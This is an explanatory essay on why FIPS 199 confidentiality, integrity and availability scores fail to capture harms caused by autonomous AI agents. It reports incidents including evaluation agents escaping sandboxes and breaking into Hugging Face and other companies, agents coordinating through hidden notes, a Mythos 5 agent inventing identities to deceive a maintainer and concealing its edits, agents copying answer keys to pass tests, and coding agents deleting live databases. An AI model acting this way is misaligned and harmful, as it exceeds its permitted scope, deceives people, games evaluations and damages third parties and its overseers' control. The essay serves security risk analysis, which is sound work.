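# Why confidentiality, integrity and availability scores miss harms done by AI agents

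## What do confidentiality, integrity and availability scores measure?

Asset classification ranks an organisation's computer systems and data by how much harm would follow if they were compromised. Security staff use the ranking to decide how strongly to protect each system. Most schemes rate the harm against three properties: confidentiality (data stay secret), integrity (nobody wrongly changes or destroys data) and availability (people can use the system and its data when they need them). Textbooks call these the CIA triad. Government departments, colleges and companies all classify in roughly this way and use the results in their budgets, audits and recovery plans.

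AI agents now appear in the same inventories. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, with some freedom to choose which ones. Unlike a payroll database, which mostly holds data, an agent may hold very little data and still have permission to delete a server or pay an invoice. Whether scores designed around data can reflect the harm an agent does by acting depends on exactly what they measure. The clearest source on this is a US federal standard from 2004.

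### Three properties and three levels

In 2002 the US Congress passed the Federal Information Security Management Act, which directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for sorting federal agencies' systems by how much protection they need. The first was NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199. Federal agencies must use it for everything except classified information and national security systems, and they may add their own designators. State and local governments and companies that run critical infrastructure may also adopt it.

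FIPS 199 defines a loss for each property. A loss of confidentiality is the unauthorised disclosure of information. A loss of integrity is the unauthorised modification or destruction of information. The legal definition of integrity also includes authenticity and "non-repudiation", which means that the author of a message or transaction cannot later deny it. A loss of availability is the disruption of access to information or the system.

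For each property, the assessor then judges how badly its loss would harm the organisation's operations, its assets or individual people, and picks one of three impact levels.

| Impact level | Adverse effect | Main functions | Assets and money | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Continue, but noticeably less effective | Minor damage or loss | Minor harm |
| Moderate | Serious | Continue, but significantly less effective | Significant damage or loss | Significant harm, short of death or life-threatening injury |
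| High | Severe or catastrophic | One or more stop | Major damage or loss | Severe harm, including death or life-threatening injury |

These illustrations are joined by "or", so any one of them can justify a level. None includes a figure. NIST lets each organisation decide what counts as a significant financial loss, and a minor loss for a large department could be a major one for a small agency.

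The levels measure the size of the harm and leave out how likely it is. Stine, Kissel and colleagues (2008), in *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories*, are explicit on this point, and they add that the assessor should generally disregard whatever safeguards would soften the blow. A system that nobody is ever likely to attack can therefore score high, and one that attackers probe every day can score low. Likelihood comes in afterwards, when analysts combine the category with information about threats and weaknesses to estimate risk. (Individual software flaws have a separate scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System or CVSS, which leans on the same three properties.)

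The assessor writes the outcome as a security category, SC:

SC = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

In one of NIST's examples, a law enforcement agency's extremely sensitive investigative files score high for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability. Information on a public web server scores "not applicable" for confidentiality, since there is nothing to keep secret, and moderate for the other two. Only confidentiality can be "not applicable", and only for a type of information. A whole system scores at least low on all three, because even a system full of public data has passwords and settings that need some protection.

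### From information types to a single level

FIPS 199 contains the definitions, and SP 800-60, a guide by Stine and colleagues, contains the method for applying them. The method has four steps, which an agency starts after deciding where one system ends and the next begins.

The first step is to list the "information types" (categories such as medical, financial or investigative information) that the system takes in, stores, processes or puts out. The guide includes a catalogue of these types, drawn from the federal government's own description of its business. It lists 98 types for agencies' missions and the ways they deliver them, from disaster monitoring to tax credits, and 72 for support work such as accounting and travel, plus a handful that NIST added. A single system normally handles only a few.

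Next the assessor looks up a provisional level for each type. The guide's second volume consists mostly of these recommendations and the reasons for them. In Stine and colleagues' table, information about payments is rated low for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and low for availability. Emergency response information is rated low, high and high, while personal identity information is rated moderate for all three. If a type isn't in the catalogue, the assessor goes back to the FIPS 199 definitions with a short list of prompts. The first prompt under each property is about how a malicious adversary could use the disclosure, modification or disruption to do harm.

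In the third step, the assessor may adjust the provisional levels, which describe a typical case, to fit the organisation, the use of the data and the stage of its life cycle. The assessor must record the reasons for any change. For example, contract information might need a moderate confidentiality level during the contract and a low one after it ends.

Finally the assessor combines the types into a category for the system. For each property, the system takes the highest level that any of its information types has received. This is the high-water mark. With the levels in the order low < moderate < high, and with information types 1 to *n*, the rule for each property is:

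system level for a property = max(low, level of type 1, ..., level of type *n*)

A second maximum then gives the overall level:

overall level = max(confidentiality level, integrity level, availability level)

NIST bases these scores only on information types, assuming for simplicity that those types also capture the worst case for the programs running on the system.

A system's level is the highest level assigned to any of its information types, so one type at high makes the whole system high. The levels are not added up, so a system with twenty types at low is still rated low, however much they might reveal together. To address this, Stine and colleagues let the assessor raise a system's level manually where data become more sensitive in bulk. They also allow this where other systems depend on the one under review, or where circumstances unrelated to its information, such as its public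 visibility or replacement cost, justify it.

In one of NIST's worked examples, a power plant's control system distributes electricity to a large military installation and handles both live sensor readings and routine office paperwork. For the sensor readings, confidentiality does not apply, but integrity and availability are both high because false or missing readings could lead to the wrong switching decisions. The paperwork rates low on all three. Under the high-water mark, the system therefore rates low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. Management then raises confidentiality to moderate, reasoning that disclosure of the system's own settings and functions would do more damage than the data types suggest. The system's overall rating is high.

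According to Stine and colleagues, the worst score determines the overall rating because the three properties depend on one another, so a breach of one usually affects the others. For example, stealing a password breaches confidentiality, but the thief can then use it to alter records (integrity) or lock out their owners (availability).

An organisation uses its system's overall impact level to choose a starting set of controls, which are safeguards such as access rules, logging, backups and staff training. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), or SP 800-53, lists the available controls, which address human error, natural disasters and structural failures as well as hostile attacks. A companion volume (NIST, 2020) sorts these controls into three baselines, one for each impact level, along with a privacy baseline that applies at every level.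 The organisation then tailors the baseline that matches its system's level.

The method is old but still in use. In April 2026, NIST announced at its *Federal Cybersecurity and Privacy Professionals Forum* (2026) that it had released the 2008 catalogue of information types as a dataset. A working draft of a successor, NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), keeps the information-type approach and proposes changes mainly to handle privacy better.

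### Outside the federal government

Public bodies often use FIPS 199 even when it does not bind them. *FIPS 199, Standards for Security Categorization*, a handout from the California Department of Technology, reprints the federal table of impact definitions. South Plains College, a public college in Texas, bases its classification matrix on the same table but prescribes a shorter procedure: identify the information assets, classify them by confidentiality, integrity and availability, and use the classification to determine the controls.

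Companies tend to use a looser scheme that resembles the federal one. They keep an asset register, which lists each system's owner, its purpose, where it runs and what data it holds. Each system also has a data-sensitivity label, usually public, internal, confidential or restricted, which largely serves as its confidentiality score. A customer database, for example, would be labelled confidential or restricted. Simpler registers often have no column for integrity, and companies consider it only where an auditor or regulator asks for it, as with financial records.

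The availability score comes from a separate exercise, the business impact analysis. The analyst asks the people who depend on a system what would happen if it stopped for an hour, a day or a week. The tolerable outage is the longest stoppage whose losses the business is willing to bear. The technical team then sets a recovery time objective, a deadline for getting the system running again that must fall within the tolerable outage. An online shop might allow 15 minutes to restore its checkout and two weeks to restore its staff newsletter.

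Federal agencies also carry out business impact analyses, and Stine and colleagues recommend checking these analyses and the scores against each other. If a system has a low availability score but a three-hour recovery objective, at least one of the two is wrong, and the system's owners should review both. In both exercises, though, the assessor starts with something happening to the system or its data and estimates the harm that would result.

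### What depends on the result

The scores most directly affect the choice of controls. Each additional control takes money to install and staff time to run. Stine and colleagues warn that an agency wastes security resources if it sets a category too high and leaves important operations exposed if it sets one too low, and that these errors compound across many systems.

The impact level also determines the rigour of all the later steps in NIST's risk management process, according to its quick-start guide for federal agencies. Those steps include assessing whether the controls work, formally deciding whether to let the system operate, and monitoring it afterwards. A low-impact system therefore gets a less rigorous assessment before launch and less rigorous monitoring once it is running. Stine and colleagues ask agencies to revisit the category at least every three years, or sooner if the system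 or the work it supports changes significantly.

A system's category also affects budgets and network design. A high category helps a manager justify capital spending on protection, while a low one is a reason to refuse it. Network designers may group systems of similar sensitivity into zones, with strict authentication for the critical zones and ordinary access controls elsewhere. When two agencies want to connect systems with different categories, such as a high system sending data to a moderate one, both should reconsider the risk and perhaps add safeguards. These decisions therefore depend on a category that, for most support systems, an assessor can assign largely by looking it up in a table.

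### Scoring an AI agent

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The document uses "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI because an executive order of 29 September requires agencies to do so. It defines an agent as a system that takes in information, interacts with its surroundings and acts on its own in pursuit of a goal that somebody has set. An agent typically consists of at least one generative model and scaffolding, the software that connects the model to its tools. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent under this definition, but a system that uses the same model to pursue a goal through a company's cloud console is.

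A hypothetical company runs a maintenance agent that looks after the rented cloud services hosting its internal applications. The agent reads tickets, in which staff report faults and make requests, and service-health logs, which record whether each service is running and how well. It holds no personal data. If it went offline for three days, engineers would do its work by hand and the company would lose little. To do its job, the agent has permission to restart and delete cloud services, buy extra capacity, and email suppliers.

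NIST, NSA and CISA call an action "uninstructed" when neither the agent's operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. If a ticket asks the maintenance agent to restart a frozen booking service and it does, the restart is instructed. If an intruder hides an order to buy twenty servers in the text of another ticket, a trick known as prompt injection, and the agent buys them, the purchase also counts as instructed because an adversary directed it. But if the agent, while working on the booking service, also deletes a second service that it takes to be redundant, and nobody asked for that, the deletion is uninstructed. The agent had permission for all three actions, so an action can be permitted and still be uninstructed.

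The boundary is not always this clear, because operators give agents goals and leave many of the steps to them. If an agent buys extra capacity to fix a slow service, one manager might consider that initiative while another considers it overreach. The three agencies also use a narrower term, "control incident", for an occurrence in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's explicit or implicit limits.

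A conventional assessor scores the maintenance agent like any other system, starting with the information it handles. The assessor considers the agent's permissions only through the information associated with them. This consists of the settings and credentials the agent uses to restart or delete services, and the orders and messages it sends when it buys things. The catalogue published by Stine and colleagues has an information type for each of these.

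| What the agent handles | Information type | Provisional levels (confidentiality, integrity, availability) | Final levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tickets | Help desk services | Low, low, low | Low, low, low |
| Service-health logs | System and network monitoring | Moderate, moderate, low | Low, low, low |
| Cloud settings and credentials | IT infrastructure maintenance | Low, low, low | Low, low, low |
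| Capacity orders and supplier emails | Goods and services acquisition | Low, low, low | Low, low, low |

Only the health logs need an adjustment. Stine and colleagues recommend moderate confidentiality for monitoring data because it can expose a network's layout, addresses and weak points. The maintenance agent's logs show only whether a service is up, how fast it responds and how full its storage is. They recommend moderate integrity because falsified monitoring data could lead staff into wrong decisions. But the agent reads a copy, and engineers consult the original, which the monitoring platform keeps. The assessor records both reasons and lowers both levels to low. A stricter assessor might leave integrity at moderate, which under the high-water mark would make the whole agent a moderate system.

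The credentials are also worth rechecking, since they give access to everything the agent can do. Stine and colleagues rate the confidentiality of credentials like these by the most sensitive information the system processes. The maintenance agent processes only information rated low, so its credentials are rated low too. The assessor also checks that the supplier emails contain no confidential bids, which would raise their confidentiality to moderate, and that the agent does not maintain applications the company wrote itself, which fall under a separate information type with moderate integrity.

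For availability, the business impact analysis matches the catalogue. A system the company can do without for three days has no urgent recovery objective, so it naturally scores low. The company's own asset register would list the same agent as "internal", with a tolerable outage of three days.

SC maintenance agent = {(confidentiality, LOW), (integrity, LOW), (availability, LOW)}

The overall level is therefore low, so the maintenance agent gets the low baseline of controls and a lighter assessment. Nobody has to review its category again for three years unless something significant changes.

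## What harm have AI agents done without being told to?

The assessor who scored the maintenance agent low never had to consider what it might do without being told to. In 2025 and 2026, some real agents deleted live systems during routine work, and others broke into companies that had nothing to do with their task. No attacker was directing them, and no operator had asked for the result.

The fullest records come from the summer of 2026, when several AI companies admitted that agents being tested had got into real organisations' systems. Records from everyday commercial use are thinner, consisting largely of social media posts by one founder and press reports that rely on unnamed employees.

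### Hacking tests that reached real companies

AI companies test how well their models can hack to learn what safeguards each model needs before release. In a common test, the capture-the-flag exercise, testers hide a piece of secret text, the flag, on a machine in a made-up network, and the agent has to break in and find it. The exercise normally runs in a sandbox, a set of virtual computers with no route to the outside world. Testers often switch off the filters that would stop a public model from hacking, to measure everything the model can do.

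The largest incident began at OpenAI in July 2026, during an evaluation called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks went looking for the answers elsewhere. They got out of the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first disclosure on 21 July that the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the solutions.

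The agents were supposed to work separately, but they coordinated by leaving notes for each other in an internal service for downloading software. Some agents divided up the work, while others read the notes and declined to take part. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and it paused. It went ahead after another agent posted "GO", without an order from any person inside or outside OpenAI.

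Over several days the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and collected credentials for internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before the company knew whose agents they were, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the site's public models. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, counts five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test material. Some of OpenAI's agents also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected servers and replace its credentials, and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

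Other bystanders had smaller losses. The agents used credentials they found online to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read what was in the other two.

None of this improved the agents' scores. Most of them had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. But some had read online that the grader would also check how they found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face in search of a proper solution. The version of the grader OpenAI was using didn't check this.

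OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. In late May, while the models were still in training, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and the internet. In early July heavy agent activity knocked out the internal software service, and the staff who dealt with the outage did not know about the earlier sighting. They rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, and restarted the evaluations. By 8 July the agents had a new board. A security alert on 19 July led to an investigation, ten days after the agents had begun searching outside services for answers. By then the agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems several days earlier.

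OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, an agent had broken into a real organisation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups these six runs into three incidents, all in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. According to the instructions, the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it open to the internet.

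In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address. In four separate runs, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke into its systems instead. The agent took credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Twice it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

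In another exercise, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and published it on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. It needed an email address to open an account. It tried several ways to raise money for a phone number, which it would have used to get an email address. Those attempts failed, but it found a free email provider. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The agent obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. It had not targeted the company, and Anthropic says the agent did not know the company existed when it published the package.

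In the third incident, an unreleased research model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's web application. It later concluded in its reasoning that the machine was real and unrelated to the exercise, and it stopped.

The earliest of these break-ins happened in April, and Anthropic identified all three on 24 July. It had reached two of the three victims by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

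It is debatable how far the agents acted without instructions. The testers had told them to break into a computer, had set no limits on where to look, and had wrongly told them that they could not reach the internet. An agent that attacks a real company because it assumes the company is fictional is, in a sense, following its instructions. Still, nobody at Anthropic or Irregular had asked for an attack on those companies, and this defence is weak for the runs in which the agent had identified the target as real in its reasoning.

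Anthropic's judgement shifted the same way. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

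Irregular had run similar tests for Google and Meta. In May 2026 Google's Gemini model entered the protected systems of three companies, again after a fictional target shared its name with a real one. Gemini stopped once it determined that the companies were real. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular notified the AI companies concerned in late July, about two months later. Google did not publicly confirm the incidents until 18 September. It said that the companies had suffered no damage and that it did not regard the behaviour as misalignment, according to *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026).

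Meta's case is less clear. On 5 August, the company acknowledged that one of its models had gained internet access through an error by Irregular and exploited a weakness in another company's systems. Willison (2026) reproduces the statement in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Irregular called it the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had already disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*. But Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a person familiar with the matter who said the agent had also changed the victim's internal systems. If so, the incident compromised integrity as well as confidentiality. Meta had not publicly confirmed which model was involved or fully explained what happened inside the other company, according to AI Incident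 Database's *Muse Spark 1.1*.

An agent can also leave its sandbox without harming anyone outside, as Kimi K3 did when it spoiled only the test it was taking. The Chinese company Moonshot AI lets anyone download this model. In August, the security firm Frontier Security reported on its test of the model's skill at defending systems, which it ran in a sandbox from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*. The agent used an unintended internet connection to find the answer key on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It then copied the key and read off the solution, as The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) describes.

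A conventional assessor would probably rate all these sandboxes low, because they contain made-up companies and practice exercises, and losing one for a day would waste some staff time. Anthropic conceded that a test environment of this kind "may appear to be low-risk", and concluded that an advanced agent can be a substantial threat even with no sensitive information around it. The victims' systems had their own owners and ratings, and those ratings may well have been accurate. But even the highest rating for Hugging Face's customer data would not have changed the rating of a sandbox at OpenAI.

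### An agent that tried to deceive people

In the break-ins, the victims mostly lost control of data and credentials, a kind of loss that fits the three scores. A case at AISI is harder to classify that way. On 28 July 2026, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking test. Unlike the other testers, AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 out-of-scope actions, spread over 10 of the test's 122 runs. Seventeen came from agents running Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

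In the most serious incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project, which is software that anyone may use and propose changes to. It researched the maintainers, who approve those changes, and invented several online identities to pressure one maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code.

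The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm from the activity, although it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being watchful. The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, and staff shut down every run within an hour of the alert.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but AISI had not forbidden it either, because it had assumed that models with safety training did not need the instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution. That can't be the whole explanation, since agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI is also unsure whether, or when, the agents treated the people they contacted as real.

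The malicious code was an attempt to compromise the integrity of somebody's software, and any security assessor would recognise it as such. The people who were lied to lost no data and could still use all their systems, but they lost some time and could no longer trust the person they thought they were dealing with. The maintenance agent could do similar harm on a smaller scale, because it has permission to email suppliers. For example, it might promise a supplier a contract that no manager had approved.

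The maintenance agent could also waste money. Mythos 5 failed to raise enough money to buy a phone number, but the maintenance agent would not need to raise any, because the company already lets it buy extra capacity.

### Damage in ordinary use

In the test cases, people had asked the agents to hack something, usually with some safeguards turned off. Agents have also done damage during routine technical work with commercial products.

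PocketOS is a small company that sells software to car rental businesses. In late April 2026 it was using Cursor, a programming tool, with an agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent hit a credential problem while working in the staging environment, where programmers try out changes before customers see them. It responded by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, that held the live customer database and its backups. The founder, Jeremy Crane, said the deletion took a single command, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) records a 30-hour outage that disrupted both PocketOS and the car rental businesses.

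Railway's early replies suggested that it could recover neither the database nor the backups, Tom's Hardware reports, and PocketOS started to rebuild what it could by hand. Railway's chief executive later told ABC News that his team restored the data from a separate set of disaster backups within 30 minutes of his speaking to Crane, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The recovery was apparently complete. Railway could therefore easily reverse a deletion that had looked permanent to PocketOS, but it did so only after its chief executive heard about the case.

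Crane blamed the systems around the agent more than the model. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Railway's software let one command erase a volume without confirmation, and the backups were stored on that same volume. The agent could also use a credential with permissions well beyond staging. PocketOS could sensibly have rated its customer database high for integrity and availability in a register, but it would have had little reason to give the staging environment the same scores.

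A dispute at Amazon concerns the same kind of action. In mid-December 2025, a customer-facing system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, was interrupted for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make some changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage affected features that customers use to manage their cloud costs, according to The Decoder's summary of the report. Several employees also described a second incident, involving another Amazon agent.

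Amazon rejects this account. A spokesperson told CRN that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI (*AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). The two accounts conflict less than the denial implies. Wrong access settings would explain why the tool was able to delete the environment but not, if the newspaper's sources are right, why it did so.

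A television production appears to have suffered greater harm. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to the production server and wiped a finished season. The deletion reportedly destroyed months of work and left the show unable to air.

### Limits of the evidence

These cases are a poor guide to how common such harm is. They became public because someone noticed them, investigated them and chose to publish. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure, and found victims who didn't know anyone had broken in. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer, but nobody can say how many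 of them harmed anyone.

Counting the successes is just as difficult. A company whose agent restarts frozen services all year without trouble has no reason to announce it. Two of the test disclosures do give the total number of runs. Anthropic reported six harmful runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI reported ten out of 122, or about one in twelve. The difference is weak evidence about the models, because Anthropic counted every run in which the internet might have been reachable, whereas AISI counted runs of one hard challenge with the internet deliberately open. The owner of a maintenance agent can't use either rate to predict how often that agent will cause harm.

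The test conditions probably made harm more likely, because the agents had difficult or impossible goals and weaker safeguards than the public products. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its agents did, and OpenAI reports that its agents attack infrastructure far less often under the settings it uses for ChatGPT. The PocketOS deletion, by contrast, happened in a commercial product with no hacking exercise involved, but it is only one case, and its cause is known mainly from the customer's account.

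Most of the detailed accounts come from organisations describing their own failures. They have the logs, but they also have reputations to protect. Outside checks have been small so far. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), three people examined the OpenAI case, spending a total of six days at the company's offices. The largest collection of cases, Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, lists 188 in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in a long list, though this doesn't make the individual cases false.

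### The cases compared

The table below lists each case with its three scores. All the scores are inferred from the system's purpose and the information it probably held, using the method NIST prescribes for information types. They apply to the system the agent was working on, which is often not the system that was harmed. A stricter assessor might raise some of them, for instance by treating OpenAI's sandbox and its wider research network as a single system.

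In most rows, the score is low and the loss fell on someone else's asset. The television server is the clearest exception. Its owner had good reason to rate it high for integrity and availability, and the agent destroyed what those ratings are meant to protect.

| Case | System the agent worked on, with inferred scores (confidentiality, integrity, availability) | Property lost | Whose asset suffered | Could anyone undo the loss? |
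|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Research sandbox: low, low, low | Confidentiality; also availability of an internal OpenAI service | Hugging Face, some of its customers, account holders on four other services, OpenAI | Partly. New credentials and rebuilt servers restored control, but copied data stay copied |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Test sandbox: low, low, low | Confidentiality | A company with the same name as the fictional target | Partly. The company can replace credentials but cannot undo the exposure of its data |
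| Claude Mythos 5 and the PyPI package | Test sandbox: low, low, low | Confidentiality and integrity | A security company and the owners of other systems that ran the package | Partly. PyPI removed the package after about an hour |
| Anthropic's research model | Test sandbox: low, low, low | Confidentiality | A company the agent found by scanning | Partly, as with Opus 4.7 |
| Google's Gemini | Test sandbox: low, low, low | Confidentiality | Three companies | Google reports no damage |
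| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Test sandbox: low, low, low | Confidentiality; reportedly integrity | One company | Unknown |
| Agents in AISI's test | Research environment: low, low, low | None confirmed; an attempt on integrity failed | A software maintainer and other people the agents contacted | Partly. AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left behind, but not the time it cost people |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Test sandbox: low, low, low | None outside the test | The testers, who lost a valid result | Yes, by repeating the test |
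| PocketOS | Staging environment: moderate, low, low | Integrity and availability | PocketOS and its car rental customers | The data, yes; the 30-hour outage, no |
| AWS and Kiro (Amazon disputes the cause) | Environment behind a customer-facing cost tool: moderate, moderate, moderate | Availability | AWS and its customers | Service returned after 13 hours |
| Television production | Production server: moderate, high, high | Integrity and availability | The production itself | Reportedly not |

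## Why can an agent with low scores still do serious harm?

In most of the recorded cases, the agent worked in a system with low scores, but the loss occurred outside that system. Five claims could explain why the scores did not reflect the risk. They need separate tests because a reader can accept one and reject another. The maintenance agent is a convenient test case because it has three low scores and wide permissions.

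### The agent as the source of the harm

In FIPS 199, NIST defines impact levels by the harm to expect "should there be a breach of security", meaning a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. An assessor scoring the maintenance agent therefore asks how bad it would be if somebody read its tickets, falsified its logs or knocked it offline, and finds that each would do little harm. Even if none of this happens, the agent could delete a service the company needs while working from genuine tickets, keeping accurate logs and running normally. The assessor's three questions don't cover this harm because the agent itself has suffered no breach.

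In their October 2026 document, NIST, NSA and CISA build this difference into their definition of a control incident. The agent must take actions it was not instructed to take, and those actions must breach policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to define the agent's task or to make sure people can oversee the agent. A control incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it need not affect anyone outside the organisation. The agencies also define a near-miss, which stops short of a control incident but carries a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

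A footnote compares this with the definition of a cybersecurity incident in the U.S. Code (2020). Under that definition, an incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises, without lawful authority, the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. An occurrence also counts if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law or an organisation's security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies.

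The footnote treats the AI system as the source of a control incident. A cybersecurity incident, by contrast, is something that happens to a system or to information, which the footnote calls the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's systems without direction. But NIST, NSA and CISA call the two types "not coextensive", because a control incident can take place outside the cyber domain altogether. Their examples are agents that move physical machinery in unauthorised ways, contact outsiders without permission, exploit a weakness or misconfiguration that a person introduced by mistake, or carry out unauthorised financial transactions. (Exploiting a misconfiguration is an odd item on this list, since many ordinary break-ins start that way.)

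The maintenance agent could produce most of the possible combinations.

| What the maintenance agent does | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts the booking service because a ticket asks for it | No | No |
| Buys twenty servers because an intruder hid the order in a ticket | No, because an adversary directed it | Yes, because the intruder broke the law or a security policy |
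| Deletes a second service that it takes to be redundant | Yes, if the loss is significant and the company had ruled this out, even implicitly | Probably, although the agent's permission to delete makes "without lawful authority" debatable |
| Buys twenty servers on its own initiative | Yes, on the same conditions | Only if the purchase breaks a law, a security rule or an acceptable use policy |
| Promises a supplier a contract that no manager approved | Yes, on the same conditions | Only if the message breaks a law, a security rule or an acceptable use policy |

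The unwanted purchase and the false promise leave everyone's data secret, accurate and available. They can still count as cybersecurity incidents, because the legal definition includes breaches of policy. FIPS 199 covers only confidentiality, integrity and availability, so a federal agency could have to log a kind of security incident that its scores were not designed to cover.

An ordinary web server can be a source of harm as well as a target, because a criminal can take it over and use it to attack other people. But the criminal has to breach the server first, and an assessor who is thinking about breaches might foresee this. The maintenance agent can do its damage without any breach.

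### Levels for data but not for running programs

The scores come from information types, and a footnote in FIPS 199 explains why. NIST acknowledges there that an information system also includes programs, and that running programs, or "system processes", need protection too and could have their own security categories. It leaves them out "in the interest of simplification", assuming that the information types already give a suitable worst case for the whole system.

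Even in this footnote, NIST treats a running program as something to protect and does not address whether anything else might need protection from it.

The assumption was reasonable in 2004, as NIST's power plant example illustrates. If the plant's control system switches power according to fixed rules, a disastrous switch is most likely to result from a false or missing sensor reading. The high rating for those readings therefore also accounts for the danger of the switching.

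The same reasoning works for any program that uses fixed rules *f* to turn data *d* into an action *f*(*d*). After a breach, the worst outcome is the most harmful action that *f* can produce from false or missing data. Someone who knows *f* can trace that action back to the data and rate the data by the harm the action would do.

An agent's actions do not follow from its data in this way. Given the same ticket and the same logs, the maintenance agent might restart a frozen service on Monday and delete and rebuild it on Tuesday. NIST, NSA and CISA point to agents' "nondeterministic nature" and their capacity to act autonomously as the reasons why control incidents raise questions beyond established security practice. If *A* is the set of actions open to the agent, the worst case is

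worst case = max(harm of *a*), for all actions *a* in *A*

This expression does not include the data. For the maintenance agent, *A* includes deleting every cloud service it can access, and a help desk ticket's low rating does not indicate how bad that would be.

An assessor could apply the power plant reasoning and rate the tickets high for integrity, because a forged ticket might trigger a deletion. This would be sensible, but it would not cover a wrong deletion made in response to a genuine ticket.

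A bug in a conventional program can do damage even when all the program's data are correct, so NIST's assumption was never quite true. It was tolerable because engineers can test a conventional program, and one that passes will usually do the same thing again in the same conditions. When an agent passes a test, engineers learn something about how often it behaves well, but they can't be sure it will behave well on the next run.

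### Harm to other people's systems

NIST measures impact on an organisation's operations, its assets and individuals, a list that omits other organisations. A careful assessor could still count some outside harm, because the individuals can be members of the public, assessors must also consider "the overall national interest", and damage to another company can lead to legal costs for the organisation. But the harm counts only if it follows from a compromise of the organisation's own information or systems.

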